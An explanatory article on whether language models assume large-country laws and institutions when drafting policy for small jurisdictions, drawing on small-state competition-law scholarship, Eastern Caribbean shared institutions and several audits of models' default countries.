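# Do Language Models Default to Large-Country Assumptions When Drafting Policy for Small Jurisdictions?

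## Small jurisdictions and the policy assumptions that fail in them

Governments now use language models to help draft laws, strategies and briefing papers. A draft for a jurisdiction of only a few hundred thousand people may contain a large-country assumption, which is a premise that holds in a populous country but not in the place the draft is for. For example, a paper on housing costs in Dominica might urge the national central bank to cut interest rates. That advice could be sensible in Canada, but Dominica has no central bank of its own. Contextual fit is how far a draft's legal, institutional and economic premises hold in the jurisdiction it is for.

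No published study appears to have scored complete policy drafts that models wrote for small states, so most of the evidence is indirect. It comes from tests of what models know about particular countries, experiments that change only the country named in a request (country-swap tests), and a much older record of human advisers who brought the laws of large countries to small ones.

During pretraining, a language model processes very large amounts of text and adjusts billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next fragment of a document well. The resulting base model can continue almost any document but does not reliably do what a person asks. Instruction tuning then trains it on sample requests and answers, and on people's ratings of its replies, so that it follows requests and gives answers people find helpful. After that, a user steers the model mainly through the prompt, meaning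 the text of the request and anything attached to it. A prompt is underspecified when the answer depends on the place but the prompt does not name one, as with "How long must an employer keep payroll records?" The model will often answer anyway, and the country whose rules the answer follows is the default jurisdiction. In retrieval, software fetches documents, such as local statutes, and adds them to the prompt without changing the model.

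### Defining a small jurisdiction

A small jurisdiction is a state, territory or self-governing region with a small population, often under about 1.5 million people. Two international bodies use this figure, and both make exceptions to it. The Commonwealth, an association mostly of former British territories, defines small states as members with 1.5 million people or fewer, plus some larger members that resemble them. The Commonwealth Scholarship Commission's *Small Commonwealth States* counts 32 of the 56 members as small states. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Small States Matters* series lists the larger members included as Botswana, Jamaica, Lesotho, Namibia and Papua New Guinea. Papua New Guinea already had more than six million people when the Secretariat explained why it belonged in the group and New Zealand and Singapore did not. The reasons included remoteness, insularity and exposure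 to natural disasters.

The World Bank uses the same threshold. Its Small States Forum had 50 members in October 2025, of which 40 had fewer than 1.5 million people and ten had slightly more (World Bank, *Small States Update*, 2025). In April 2023, 42 members were below the threshold and eight were above it: Botswana, Gabon, The Gambia, Guinea-Bissau, Jamaica, Lesotho, Namibia and Qatar (World Bank, 2023). Ordinary population growth can move a country out of the formal category without any change in its courts or ministries.

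The countries covered by the World Bank's *Small States* page range from Luxembourg and Iceland to Tuvalu and Guinea-Bissau, and all are sovereign states. Jersey, Guernsey, Greenland and the Faroe Islands make their own laws in many fields but do not appear. When the University of Malta organised a conference on competition law in 1998, it chose the phrase "small jurisdictions" over "small states" so that island provinces and dependencies could take part, according to *Competition constraints in small jurisdictions*.

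Population is also a poor measure of a market. A later version of that paper, *Competition law and policy in small states*, notes that size can equally mean land area or gross domestic product, and that no definition of a small state is generally accepted. One alternative in the earlier version is an index that multiplies population by real consumption spending, which would reflect the number of buyers and the value of what they buy.

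Michal Gal's lecture *Size Does Matter* (2006) defines a small economy as an independent jurisdiction that can support only a few competitors in most of its industries. Population is not part of the definition, but it affects how many competitors an economy can support, as do how widely people are scattered and how open the borders are to trade. The resulting classification differs from the official lists. New Zealand and Singapore, which the Commonwealth leaves out, are small economies under this definition, while Liechtenstein, Andorra and Monaco are not, because their markets have in effect merged with those of their neighbours.

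A place can therefore be small in one respect and not in another. A policy draft on supermarket prices in Andorra could reasonably assume competition from shops across the Spanish border, but not a civil service as large as Spain's. Gal (2012), in *Merger Policy for Small and Micro Jurisdictions*, adds a category for the most extreme cases, micro-economies, which have up to 200,000 people and are not absorbed in this way into a larger neighbour. Excluding places with fewer than 50,000 people, Gal counted 23 micro-economies, almost all of them islands.

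### Legal, institutional and economic assumptions

A legal assumption concerns which statutes, courts and powers exist. Liechtenstein had no competition law of its own when Gal wrote in 2012. Competition rules applied there through the European Economic Area, which extends the European Union's single market to a few non-members. The supranational EFTA Surveillance Authority investigated violations that affected EU states. A draft advising Liechtenstein to tighten its national competition act would have referred to a statute that did not exist. A power may also exist but have little effect. If a small state puts heavy conditions on a foreign company for which it is a minor market, the company can leave, and Gal argues that this makes the threat of prohibition hard to believe.

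Institutional assumptions are about who will do the work, and drafts for large countries routinely assign it to a specialist agency. Gal cites the economist Abel Mateus's estimate that a competition authority needs five to seven professionals per million people to function effectively. At that ratio, a jurisdiction of 200,000 people would have roughly one professional, who would have to gather the evidence, analyse the market, write the decision and defend it in court.

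A less obvious assumption is that officials are strangers to the people they regulate. Gal observes that business and political elites often overlap in small economies, so the law needs deliberate arrangements to keep decisions independent. Gal proposes, among other measures, that a regulator who exempts a firm from a rule should either state the economic grounds and the date of the next review or submit the decision to an impartial judicial body. In a large administration, an official with a personal interest usually steps aside and lets a qualified colleague decide, but a one-person office has no colleague to take over.

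The most common economic assumption behind a policy is that many firms compete, or would if the government removed obstacles. Gal's lecture shows with simple numbers why this may be false. Suppose a factory must make 10,000 units a year to reach its lowest cost per unit. If the whole country buys 10,000 units, the market has room for one efficient firm; if it buys 20,000, there is room for two. A third would not bring the benefits a textbook predicts, since all three would then produce at too small a scale. The market may therefore stay concentrated without misconduct, and a rule that treats concentration as evidence of misconduct will give wrong results. American merger thresholds, for instance, could stop firms in a small market from combining to reach an efficient size.

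Enforcement may backfire for the same reason. Gal describes a market that can support two firms, where the authority finds that one has broken the law and imposes a remedy so burdensome that the firm closes. If newcomers face high barriers to entry, a remedy meant to protect competition has created a monopoly. In a market with thirty firms, the same penalty would hardly affect prices.

### Fixed costs and the size of an agency

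Many of these mismatches arise because some costs do not shrink with population. For example, a hypothetical agency that costs $3 million a year would cost $30 per person in a jurisdiction of 100,000 people, but about one cent per person in a country of 330 million, roughly the population of the United States. To match that $30 per person, the larger country would have to spend $9.9 billion a year on the agency.

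| Population | Cost per head of a $3 million agency | Staff at 5 to 7 professionals per million people |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $300 | fewer than 0.1 |
| 100,000 | $30 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| 200,000 | $15 | 1 to 1.4 |
| 1.5 million | $2 | 7.5 to 10.5 |
| 330 million | about 1 cent | 1,650 to 2,310 |

The first calculation somewhat overstates the problem, because a small place has fewer firms to inspect and could run a cheaper office. The staffing ratio in the last column understates it, because it scales the office down in proportion to population, which gives a fraction of a person at the top of the table. The true cost lies between the two, since some tasks grow with the number of cases while others have a minimum size.

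Gal gives an example of a task that takes a minimum amount of work however small the country is. Two shops on an island each sell 500 radios a year and earn €2,000 from them. They merge, raise prices, and together earn €5,000. Buyers lose about €1,000 a year, or €5,000 over five years. To establish this, an authority must define the market, collect sales figures and judge whether anyone else could start selling radios. These steps are much the same whether the country has 90,000 people or 90 million, so the inquiry could easily cost more than the harm it prevents.

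Being small is not in itself a reason to regulate less. Gal weighs rules by adding their process costs (the expense of gathering facts and deciding) to their error costs (the damage from wrong decisions), and small size tends to raise both. A mistaken approval does more lasting damage where new competitors rarely appear to correct it. Mechanical rules suit a government with few staff because they take little work to apply, but generalisations about markets fit a small economy badly, which is a reason to judge each case separately. A draft that copies a rule from a large country also copies that country's balance between the two costs.

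Governments have spread the expense by sharing agencies. If five jurisdictions of 100,000 people share the $3 million agency, the cost falls from $30 to $6 a head. The World Bank's 2025 update recommends regional approaches to overcome such diseconomies of scale. Governments can also give one body several jobs. Guernsey gave one body both competition enforcement and the regulation of particular industries, which larger countries usually keep separate. In 2012, Guernsey was also enforcing competition law jointly with Jersey. A reader familiar only with large countries would not expect these arrangements.

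### Powers held above the state

Eight Eastern Caribbean governments share one currency and one central bank, the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank (ECCB). Six are independent states: Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. The other two, Anguilla and Montserrat, are British Overseas Territories. A Monetary Council with one minister from each government meets three times a year and directs monetary and credit policy, according to the ECCB's *Monetary Policy* page. The exchange rate has been 2.70 Eastern Caribbean dollars to one US dollar since July 1976.

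The fixed exchange rate leaves little room for a separate interest-rate policy when money can cross borders freely. The ECCB also says that underdeveloped financial markets limit its influence over interest rates, which commercial banks set themselves, subject to a minimum rate on savings deposits. A paper urging Saint Lucia to lower its policy rate would therefore overestimate what a rate cut could do. It would also wrongly treat the decision as Saint Lucia's own, when the country's minister holds one of eight seats on a council whose main commitment is the peg.

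Telecommunications follow a different pattern. In May 2000, five of the eight governments (Dominica, Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines) signed a treaty creating the Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority, or ECTEL. The World Bank's *Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority (ECTEL)* page describes a structure with a council of ministers, a regional directorate and a national commission in every member state. Under the treaty, published in the Attorney General's Chambers of Saint Lucia's *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia (2023)*, ECTEL maintains a regional plan for radio frequencies and reviews licence applications. It mostly makes recommendations on fees, technical standards, licence terms and licence suspensions. Each state must pass its own legislation and run its own National Telecommunications Regulatory Commission.

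A draft may wrongly propose a self-sufficient national regulator, duplicating expertise the five states already share, or wrongly treat ECTEL as a regional government that can issue orders to them. The treaty also eases the problem of officials who know the people they regulate. ECTEL's board has one member from each state, and a member with a private interest in a matter must disclose it and take no part, so members from the other four states can decide. A national board drawn from a population of 70,000 might struggle to find replacements with as few ties to the parties.

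The membership and powers of the region's shared institutions vary by subject, so a drafter who knows only that they exist can still make mistakes. Antigua and Barbuda uses the common currency but is not among ECTEL's five founding states. The ECCB supervises banks, while oversight of credit unions and other non-bank lenders remains largely national. The IMF's *Eastern Caribbean Currency Union* (2026) report criticised that oversight as uneven and called for a regional body to be created promptly to set standards for non-banks. It also favoured harmonised rules, under a regional authority, for the citizenship-by-investment programmes that several of these governments run. The regulator responsible for these areas may therefore change within a year or two. The IMF also found significant gaps in the region's economic and fiscal statistics, so a draft that assumes a full set of national data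 may rely on figures that nobody has collected.

### The same mistake among human advisers

Lawyers call a rule or institution copied from one legal system into another a legal transplant. In *Legal Transplants*, the legal historian Alan Watson (1974) argued that societies borrow their laws far more than they develop them from their own experience, so most law operates in a society very different from the one that first produced it. A later chapter, also titled *Legal Transplants*, gives an economic explanation. Borrowing may not serve society best, but it is efficient for lawmakers: "It saves them from thinking!" This explanation also applies to language models, which can produce a full draft statute in a minute.

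Watson's thesis met strong opposition. According to Graziadei's history of the debate, the comparative lawyer Pierre Legrand denied that legal transplants are possible, arguing that a rule takes its meaning from the culture that interprets it, so only its words can be transferred. If Watson is right, foreign origin is not a defect in a borrowed draft, since nearly every legal system contains many foreign rules that work. Legrand's position implies that even a perfect copy becomes a different rule in the jurisdiction that adopts it. The small-state cases above do not require accepting either view in full, because a clause that assigns a duty to an agency fails wherever that agency does not exist.

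Political scientists call the wider process policy transfer. *Learning from abroad* (Dolowitz and Marsh, 2000) describes it as the use of knowledge about policies, institutions and ideas from one political setting to develop those of another. Stone (2003) contrasts successful transfers with "inappropriate, uninformed or incomplete" ones. In an uninformed transfer, the borrower does not understand how the policy works in its original setting. In an incomplete transfer, the borrower copies the rule but leaves out something that made it work, such as a trained inspectorate. An inappropriate transfer ignores differences between the two places. This type is closest to the large-country assumption, since a drafter may understand the original policy perfectly and still choose one that does not suit the new setting.

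Gal's work connects this general literature to the problem of size. In the Barbados lecture, Gal asked whether small economies can simply copy the laws of larger ones and answered "a definite no". Yet Gal found that small economies often gave no systematic weight to size in their competition policy and relied on the statutes and case law of large jurisdictions. Scholarship offered them little else to draw on, because writing on competition policy had mostly concerned large economies, as the abstract of Gal's law-review article, also called *Size Does Matter*, notes. The World Bank, introducing its new strategy for small states, drew a similar lesson from decades of work with them, that "a one-size-fits-all development model does not work".

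### Why borrowing is often sensible

Gal also offers a good defence of copying. Small jurisdictions face what the 2012 paper calls a "follower push" towards the law of large ones, and much of it is rational. A ready-made statute saves a government the cost of working out what the law should say, a fixed cost that weighs most on the smallest governments. It comes with court decisions and commentary that make its meaning more certain, and the country of origin keeps producing more of both. Exporters have fewer rules to learn, and a foreign company that would not study an unfamiliar code to reach 90,000 customers may enter a market whose rules it already knows. International models can also help a government resist local interest groups, which find it harder to argue for a self-serving exception when a recognised standard exists.

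Gal contrasts this with the "unique characteristics pull", the ways in which a place's economy and institutions call for different rules. The two pulls often favour the same rules, and even a micro-economy can adopt many of a large country's definitions and legal tests unchanged. The difficulty is finding the provisions where local conditions outweigh the advantages of copying. Gal's examples suggest looking first at those that depend on staff, market structure or bargaining power. A place may also copy laws because of political ties, without weighing local conditions. Gal notes that dependencies often have laws that strongly resemble those of the larger country they belong to, even where the benefits don't justify the burden of applying them.

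This defence covers some model-written drafts better than others. A government that knowingly adopts a Danish statute, as Greenland and the Faroe Islands did with competition law, can consult Danish judgments when a clause is unclear. But a language model may combine phrases and institutions from several countries without identifying any of them. Officials who receive such a draft have in effect borrowed law without knowing whose, so they cannot look up the case law and commentary that made borrowing worthwhile.

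## Which country a model assumes when none is named

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) asked seven models about public rules, in English and in Chinese, without naming a country, to see which country's rules the answers would reflect. They did not ask for policy drafts, but governments legislate on most of the topics they covered.

### How the audit worked

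Wang and Suresh wrote 60 underspecified prompts on topics including taxes, labour rules, public services, competition enforcement, civil service recruitment, foreign investment review and disaster relief. Each prompt is a short noun phrase, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" or "Public procurement oversight mechanisms", and names no country, statute or agency. A bilingual researcher wrote matching English and Chinese versions.

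Four of the models came from American developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). Several are among the smaller, cheaper models in their families, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

The audit also varied the system prompt, an instruction a chatbot's operator gives the model before the user's question. In one condition the researchers added no system prompt, although a company serving a model may add hidden instructions of its own. In the second they told the model to be a helpful assistant and answer directly and concisely, and in the third they told it to give only one answer and "state your single best response". None of these instructions mentioned a country. The 60 prompts, seven models, two languages and three conditions produced 2,520 answers.

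A bilingual annotator read all of them without knowing which model had written which, and recorded the country whose framework each answer mainly used:

- US, China or Other: the answer relies on a single jurisdiction, either by name or through its institutions, such as the Internal Revenue Service. "Other" covers every single jurisdiction outside the United States and China, for example the United Kingdom, the European Union or India.
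- Multiple: the answer names two or more jurisdictions and does not commit to one.
- Generic: the answer stays with general principles, so a reader cannot infer a country.
- None: the model refuses or goes off topic.

A second coder independently relabelled 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 125, or 83.3%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.78. It fell to 0.72 when the only question was whether an answer had settled on one country. So many of the disagreements were probably about whether a vague answer implicitly followed one country's rules, which is hard for human readers to judge too.

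### What the models assumed

The table gives the percentage of answers with each label. Refusals and off-topic answers were too rare to affect the totals.

| Instruction | Models developed in | Prompt language | US | China | Other | Multiple | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | US | English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| None added | US | Chinese | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 48.8 |
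| None added | China | English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 61.1 | 13.3 |
| None added | China | Chinese | 1.1 | 61.7 | 0.6 | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| Be helpful | US | English | 30.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Be helpful | US | Chinese | 1.2 | 44.6 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 46.2 |
| Be helpful | China | English | 18.9 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 26.7 | 52.2 |
| Be helpful | China | Chinese | 1.7 | 46.1 | 0.6 | 11.7 | 40.0 |
| Give one answer | US | English | 69.6 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
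| Give one answer | US | Chinese | 0.0 | 58.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 39.6 |
| Give one answer | China | English | 81.1 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Give one answer | China | Chinese | 5.6 | 46.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 47.2 |

In the audit, the seven models together used a US framework in 74.5% of their answers to English prompts when the system prompt required a single answer. With no added instruction, the US-developed models used a US framework in 29.2% of English answers, and the Chinese-developed models in 16.1%. Nearly all the other answers from the US-developed models either compared several countries or stayed generic. The pooled figure without the instruction is about 24%, so requiring a single answer roughly tripled the share that used a US framework, even though the instruction gave no information about where the user was.

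The instruction to give a single answer also brought in more countries. When US-developed models settled on one country in English without being told to, they chose the United States 95.9% of the time. Under the instruction, that share dropped to 75.9%, because about a fifth of all their answers now followed some other jurisdiction. Some topics hardly allow an American answer. For example, one prompt was about value-added tax, which the United States does not have at the national level. The label "Other" covers every remaining jurisdiction, so the results do not show whether any model ever answered with the rules of a small one.

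Switching from English to Chinese changed the default country almost completely. In Chinese, US-developed models hardly ever used American rules, and used China's in 43% to 59% of answers, depending on the instruction. Wang and Suresh measured the shift as the share of answers using American rules in English minus the share in Chinese. For US-developed models, the difference was 28.3 percentage points (95% interval 17.1 to 40.4) with no added instruction and 69.6 points under the single-answer instruction. All seven models used American rules more often in English than in Chinese in every condition. The developer's nationality mattered much less, since the Chinese-developed models also preferred American rules when they had to choose one country in English.

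Many small jurisdictions share an official language with a far larger country, so a model that infers the country from the language may assume the wrong one. An official in Dominica who writes in English gives the model the same signal as an official in Washington. Macau has its own legal system and fewer than a million people, but an official there who writes in Chinese could receive the rules of mainland China.

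Models also differed considerably. Across the three conditions combined, GPT-5.4 used a US framework in 25.0% of English answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 43.3%, Llama 3.1 8B in 49.4% and Gemini 3 Flash in 53.9%. A government could therefore double or halve the rate by switching models while asking the same questions.

### Why drafting resembles the single-answer condition

A comparison of several countries may be a good answer to someone who asks how minimum wages work, but a draft minimum wage act has to commit to one arrangement for who sets the wage, how often, what the penalty is and where an employer can appeal. A request for a draft therefore probably affects a model more like the single-answer instruction than like no instruction at all, which would make the higher figures more relevant.

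This is an inference, and there are reasons to think real drafting goes better. An official would usually name the country, or paste in a letter that mentions a ministry and a currency. A model could leave a blank for the agency's name, or ask which country the user means. Wang and Suresh describe their prompts as diagnostic probes that do not represent ordinary requests for help.

However, a draft involves many choices, and an official who names the country at the start may not repeat it when later asking about the usual notice period or a reasonable fine. Suppose a draft involves 20 such choices and the model falls back on another country's rule in one case in 20. If the errors were independent, about 64% of drafts would contain at least one. Real errors probably cluster, since a model that has used one American definition may well continue with the provisions that go with it. Fewer drafts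 would then contain errors, but those drafts would contain more of them on average.

The lower figures can also miss large-country assumptions, because the labels record only whether an answer relies on a particular country. An answer that recommends an independent regulator with separate legal, economic and investigation teams would count as Generic if it named no country, yet a jurisdiction of 70,000 people could not staff it. A comparison of the United States, Germany and India would count as Multiple, though all three are large. The 29.2% therefore measures only American defaults, and the share of answers with some large-country assumption could be much higher.

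### Questions from real users

Real questions usually give more context than a noun phrase. In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected 3,077 English questions that people had asked chatbots between 2023 and 2025, and tested three models on questions of this kind. An answer failed if the question gave no sign of a country and the answer presented American laws, agencies, dollar amounts or professional standards as though they applied everywhere. An answer passed if it said its information was American.

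GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 9.1% of answers on average. One user asked whether government agencies hire appraisal trainees, with nothing in the question to indicate the United States. The model answered yes, listed the Internal Revenue Service, the Department of Agriculture's Farm Service Agency and the Army Corps of Engineers, and directed the user to the US government's jobs website.

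The denominator of the 9.1% includes questions that have the same answer everywhere, such as which foods are high in protein. The figure is therefore not comparable with the 29.2% in the other audit, and the rate among questions that depend on the country must be higher. Two human annotators also had trouble agreeing on the failure label, with a kappa of only 0.28 at first and 0.40 after they discussed their disagreements. Readers evidently find it easier to identify which country an answer relies on than to judge whether it relies on the United States improperly. GPT-5.4 mini produced the labels for the main results, after matching the human label in 83% of 31 test cases.

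With web search turned on, the average failure rate was still 13.1%. Gemini's rate fell from about 14% to 9%, but GPT-5.4's rose from 3–5% to 8–10%, and Claude's from about 10% to 21%. Ceron and colleagues ran statistical tests only for improvement, and only Gemini's was significant. When a question doesn't name a country, a search engine also has to infer one, and it may well return American pages.

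### Familiar values and foreign agencies

During the 2026 tax season, Canadian accountants were correcting AI-generated advice that applied US tax rules to Canadian taxpayers, according to a magazine report that Wang and Suresh cite. An audit of the free version of ChatGPT from a Canadian point of view looked for the same fault more systematically, using 72 prompts that named no country. Most of the prompts covered ten domains about institutions, and the rest covered one domain about values. The auditors put each prompt to ChatGPT five times, for a total of 360 answers. During the test, the free service switched between GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini, as it would for an ordinary user.

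When asked about values, ChatGPT consistently stressed community and public provision, principles that Canadians would recognise as their own. But it frequently relied on American laws, agencies and procedures when asked about institutions, without identifying them as American. The audit argues that this combination makes the error harder to notice, because readers have less reason to check the agencies in an answer that sounds Canadian. This effect on readers is plausible but untested, since the experiment examined only the answers.

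The free version of ChatGPT often overlooked Canada, even though Canada has about 40 million people and publishes its laws in English. Unless the service passes on the user's location, a Canadian and a Dominican who type the same words have sent the same prompt and can expect much the same answer. That answer will fit Dominica worse, however. A Canadian reader who finds an American federal agency in a draft can usually replace it with a Canadian federal agency that does similar work. In Dominica, the equivalent body may be a regional organisation or one official with several other duties, or may not exist.

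### What surveys of models' values measure

A separate and larger body of research examines whose opinions models express, usually by giving a model questions from an international opinion survey and comparing its answers with those of people in each country. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2024) used this method and found that a model's default answers were closest to opinion in the United States and parts of Western Europe. Tao et al. (2024) reported a similar pattern with the World Values Survey, which has covered morals and beliefs in more than 100 countries since 1981.

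In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), Haslett, Huang and colleagues gave two surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models. All 20 answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model to answer as a Chinese person, reduced this tendency only slightly.

The Toronto company Transformer Lab asked versions of GPT, Claude Opus, Grok, Llama and Qwen ten questions from the World Values Survey on which Canadians and Americans differ most. The company expected the answers to reflect American values, but McIntyre (2026), in *The world's leading AI models may be more Canadian than American*, reports that they were more often closer to Canadian opinion, most clearly on confidence in government, immigration and national pride. On the importance of religion and whether most people can be trusted, they were closer to American opinion. Claude would not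 give opinions unless the researchers told it to answer as a Canadian or an American.

These two results are compatible because each study compared models with only two countries. A model can be closer to Americans than to Chinese people, closer still to Canadians, and perhaps closest to some other population. Transformer Lab's co-founder Ali Asaria told McIntyre that the company might add Australia and New Zealand, which could show whether the models' responses are specifically Canadian or typical of wealthy, educated Western populations.

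Models also differ from one another. The Economist, as quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), asked 25 frontier models World Values Survey questions and placed them on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with economic security to self-expression. Most fell in the self-expression half, according to the investor Tunguz, but they were far apart within it. GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had nearly the same position, while R1 and DeepSeek's V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the secular axis. A company's home country is therefore a poor predictor of the values its models express.

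Language matters in these surveys too, though findings differ somewhat on how much. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu put 260 survey items to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. Answers clustered by language more than by model. Haslett and Huang's team found that Chinese prompts hardly brought models closer to Chinese opinion. Both findings can be true if changing the language shifts the answers, but mostly not towards what Chinese people think.

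### Why shared values do not make the institutions right

Models' default values and default jurisdictions seem to behave differently. Chinese prompts moved models only slightly towards Chinese opinion in Haslett and Huang's experiment, but in Wang and Suresh's audit they replaced American institutions with Chinese ones almost entirely. The studies used different sets of models, so the contrast is only suggestive, but a single underlying bias towards America seems unlikely to explain both results.

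The two kinds of question also have different standards of correctness. A survey item measures how strongly someone agrees with a statement, and an answer near the national average counts as a match. A question about who hears an appeal against a licensing decision has a right answer in each jurisdiction, and a close answer is still wrong. A model's survey answers might match a country's view that dismissed workers deserve protection, while its draft policy refers those workers to a labour tribunal that the country does not have.

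A small jurisdiction can share a larger country's values but have different institutions. People in Guernsey may hold much the same opinions as people in England, but a model could match British opinion perfectly without having any information about Guernsey's combined regulator. Evidence that a model's opinions suit a country therefore doesn't show that its policy drafts will. A model's opinions also can't be compared with those of a population that nobody has surveyed.

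When researchers asked ChatGPT to compare places, it tended to choose the United States, Western Europe and parts of East Asia as "better", "smarter" or "more innovative", according to the University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026). This bias could affect which countries a model recommends as examples to follow, but it does not establish which country's law the model applies when the prompt names none.

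### Defaults that change with the wording

The default country can vary with the model and the wording of the prompt, which makes it harder for users to spot than if it were always the United States. *Geography According to ChatGPT* (Janowicz, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 answered Japan in 168 of 200 runs when given the prompt "Name a country, please.", but answered Canada in 104 of 200 when the prompt was "Please name a country." GPT-4.1 chose Brazil in 190 of 200 runs, while GPT-5 mostly chose Japan and gave Brazil only four times.

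They also propose a way to measure how firmly a model holds a default. It uses temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness enters the choice of each word. At a very low temperature a model nearly always gives its likeliest answer, and as the temperature rises, others begin to appear. The strength of a default is proportional to the lowest temperature at which some other answer becomes reasonably common:

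min{T > 0 : p(i) > δ for some i ≠ c*}

Here T is the temperature, c* is the default answer, p(i) is how often another answer i appears, and δ is the frequency the researcher decides to count as common. In the country experiment, GPT-5.1 occasionally named a country other than Japan or Canada only after the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0.

Naming a country is much simpler than applying its law, so a model that names Japan when asked for any country will not necessarily use Japanese employment law when asked about dismissal. Defaults also depend on the type of thing requested. Janowicz and colleagues describe an earlier study by Liu and colleagues in which all 11 models named the San Diego Zoo when asked for a zoo, ten named the Everglades for a wetland, and eight mostly named Paris for a city. Across about 300 types of place, the answers leaned towards the United States and the West. A model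 could likewise have one default for tax and another for data protection.

In the jurisdiction audit, Wang and Suresh used one English wording for each topic, a temperature of 0.1 and a single answer per combination. The direction of their result held when they left out any one model or any one group of topics, but they did not reword the prompts, so a figure such as 29.2% might well change with different wording. Informal tests by officials have the same limitation. If one official asks about procurement thresholds and the answer contains no American law, another who words the question slightly differently may still get an answer that does.

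The default countries these studies name are the United States, China, Japan, Brazil and Canada, all of which have tens of millions of people or more. *Location Not Found* (2026) tests for the same kind of assumption in 12 languages, but its benchmark targets countries with at least a million native speakers of the language being tested, which excludes most small jurisdictions.

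## Why populous countries dominate the answers

*Location Not Found* uses LocQA, a benchmark of 44 questions whose answers vary by country, such as "What is the retirement age?" and "What is the mandatory duration of parental leave?" None of the questions names a country. Sixteen annotators translated them into 12 languages and looked up the correct answers for the countries where people speak each language. This gave 49 language-country pairs and 2,156 answers (44 per pair). The pairs cover 46 countries because the United States, Canada and Switzerland each appear under two languages.

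Researchers from Google and Bar-Ilan University asked 32 models the questions without further instructions. The newest models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. The researchers then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify which countries' correct answers each response contained. Its judgments matched those of human readers in 92% of a sample of 80.

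### The American answer in other languages

The US bias score covers the 11 languages other than English. It compares how often responses include the American answer with how often they would do so by coincidence:

B_US = P_obs − P_exp

P_obs is the share of responses that contain the answer valid in the United States. P_exp is the share of correct local answers that happen to match the American one. The subtraction matters because countries often have the same rule. LocQA lists the drinking age as 21 in both Indonesia and the United States, so a model that answers "21" in Indonesian may be right. If the American answer to a question were also correct in five of the 20 countries listed for Spanish, P_exp for that question would be 0.25.

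Averaged over all models, responses included the American answer 50% of the time, compared with an expected 26%. The score is the difference, 0.24. Scores for individual models ranged from about zero (Falcon 3) to 0.42 (Grok 4).

LocQA sorts the responses with an American element into categories. In the largest category, the model also gave the correct local answer, so a score of 0.24 does not mean that 24% of the responses were wrong.

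| Category | What the response does | Share of responses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Gives the local answer and adds the American one | 17.5% | A question in Korean about "my" telephone code brings up +82 for South Korea, but also +1 |
| Selection | Picks the local answer that matches the American one when several are valid | 8.7% | A question in Spanish about the emergency number brings "911", which works in Mexico but is wrong for Spain |
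| Erasure | Replaces the local answer with the American one | 6.5% | A question in French about when the constitution was signed brings 17 September 1787 |
| Framing | Explains the local answer by comparison with the United States | 1.4% | An answer about Spanish verbs adds the English forms for comparison |

The remaining matches were coincidences, like the Indonesian drinking age. When a model lists several answers, someone who only wants information can skip an unnecessary American telephone code, so including it is often harmless. A draft statute can use only one of those answers, and LocQA did not test which one the model would keep. In Wang and Suresh's audit, models used American frameworks more often in English when they had to give a single answer.

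Bias also varied by topic. It was highest, at 0.30, for questions about the state and country, which include parental leave, compulsory schooling and working hours. It was only 0.05 for law, but this is weak evidence of low bias. The law category has only a few questions, and some allow little more than a yes or no, such as whether carrying pepper spray is illegal. The American answer was correct locally 54% of the time, which left little room for a higher score.

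### Population and countries that share a language

For languages spoken in several countries, LocQA also has a regional bias score, calculated separately for each country c:

B_R(c) = P_obs(c) / P_exp(c)

P_obs(c) is country c's share of all matches between the model's responses and the countries' correct answers. P_exp(c) is the country's share of the correct answers in the dataset, with extra weight for answers that several countries have in common. A country with 4% of the matches and 5% of the expected total would score 4/5, or 0.8. Scores above 1 indicate over-representation.

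In Spanish, the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina scored above 1, while Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador scored below it. In French, France was over-represented, and Haiti, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Mali were under-represented. In English, the United States was over-represented, and South Africa, New Zealand and Australia were under-represented. Australia is rich and has about 27 million people, so under-representation isn't limited to small or poor countries.

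Scores rose with the number of people in each country who speak the language, including second-language speakers. The correlation was 0.64 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). The best fit used the logarithm of the number of speakers and explained 41% of the variation in scores. On that fit, a country with ten times as many speakers scores 0.19 higher.

Such a default can reasonably be defended, because a model that has no information about the user and must give one answer will be right most often if it assumes the country with the most users. LocQA treats countries as equals, so it counts this strategy as bias. However, the strategy's errors always fall on the same people. Users in the United States would get the right answer nearly every time, while users in Dominica would get it only where their country's rule happened to match the American one. The model could also avoid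 guessing by asking which country the user means or stating which country its answer applies to.

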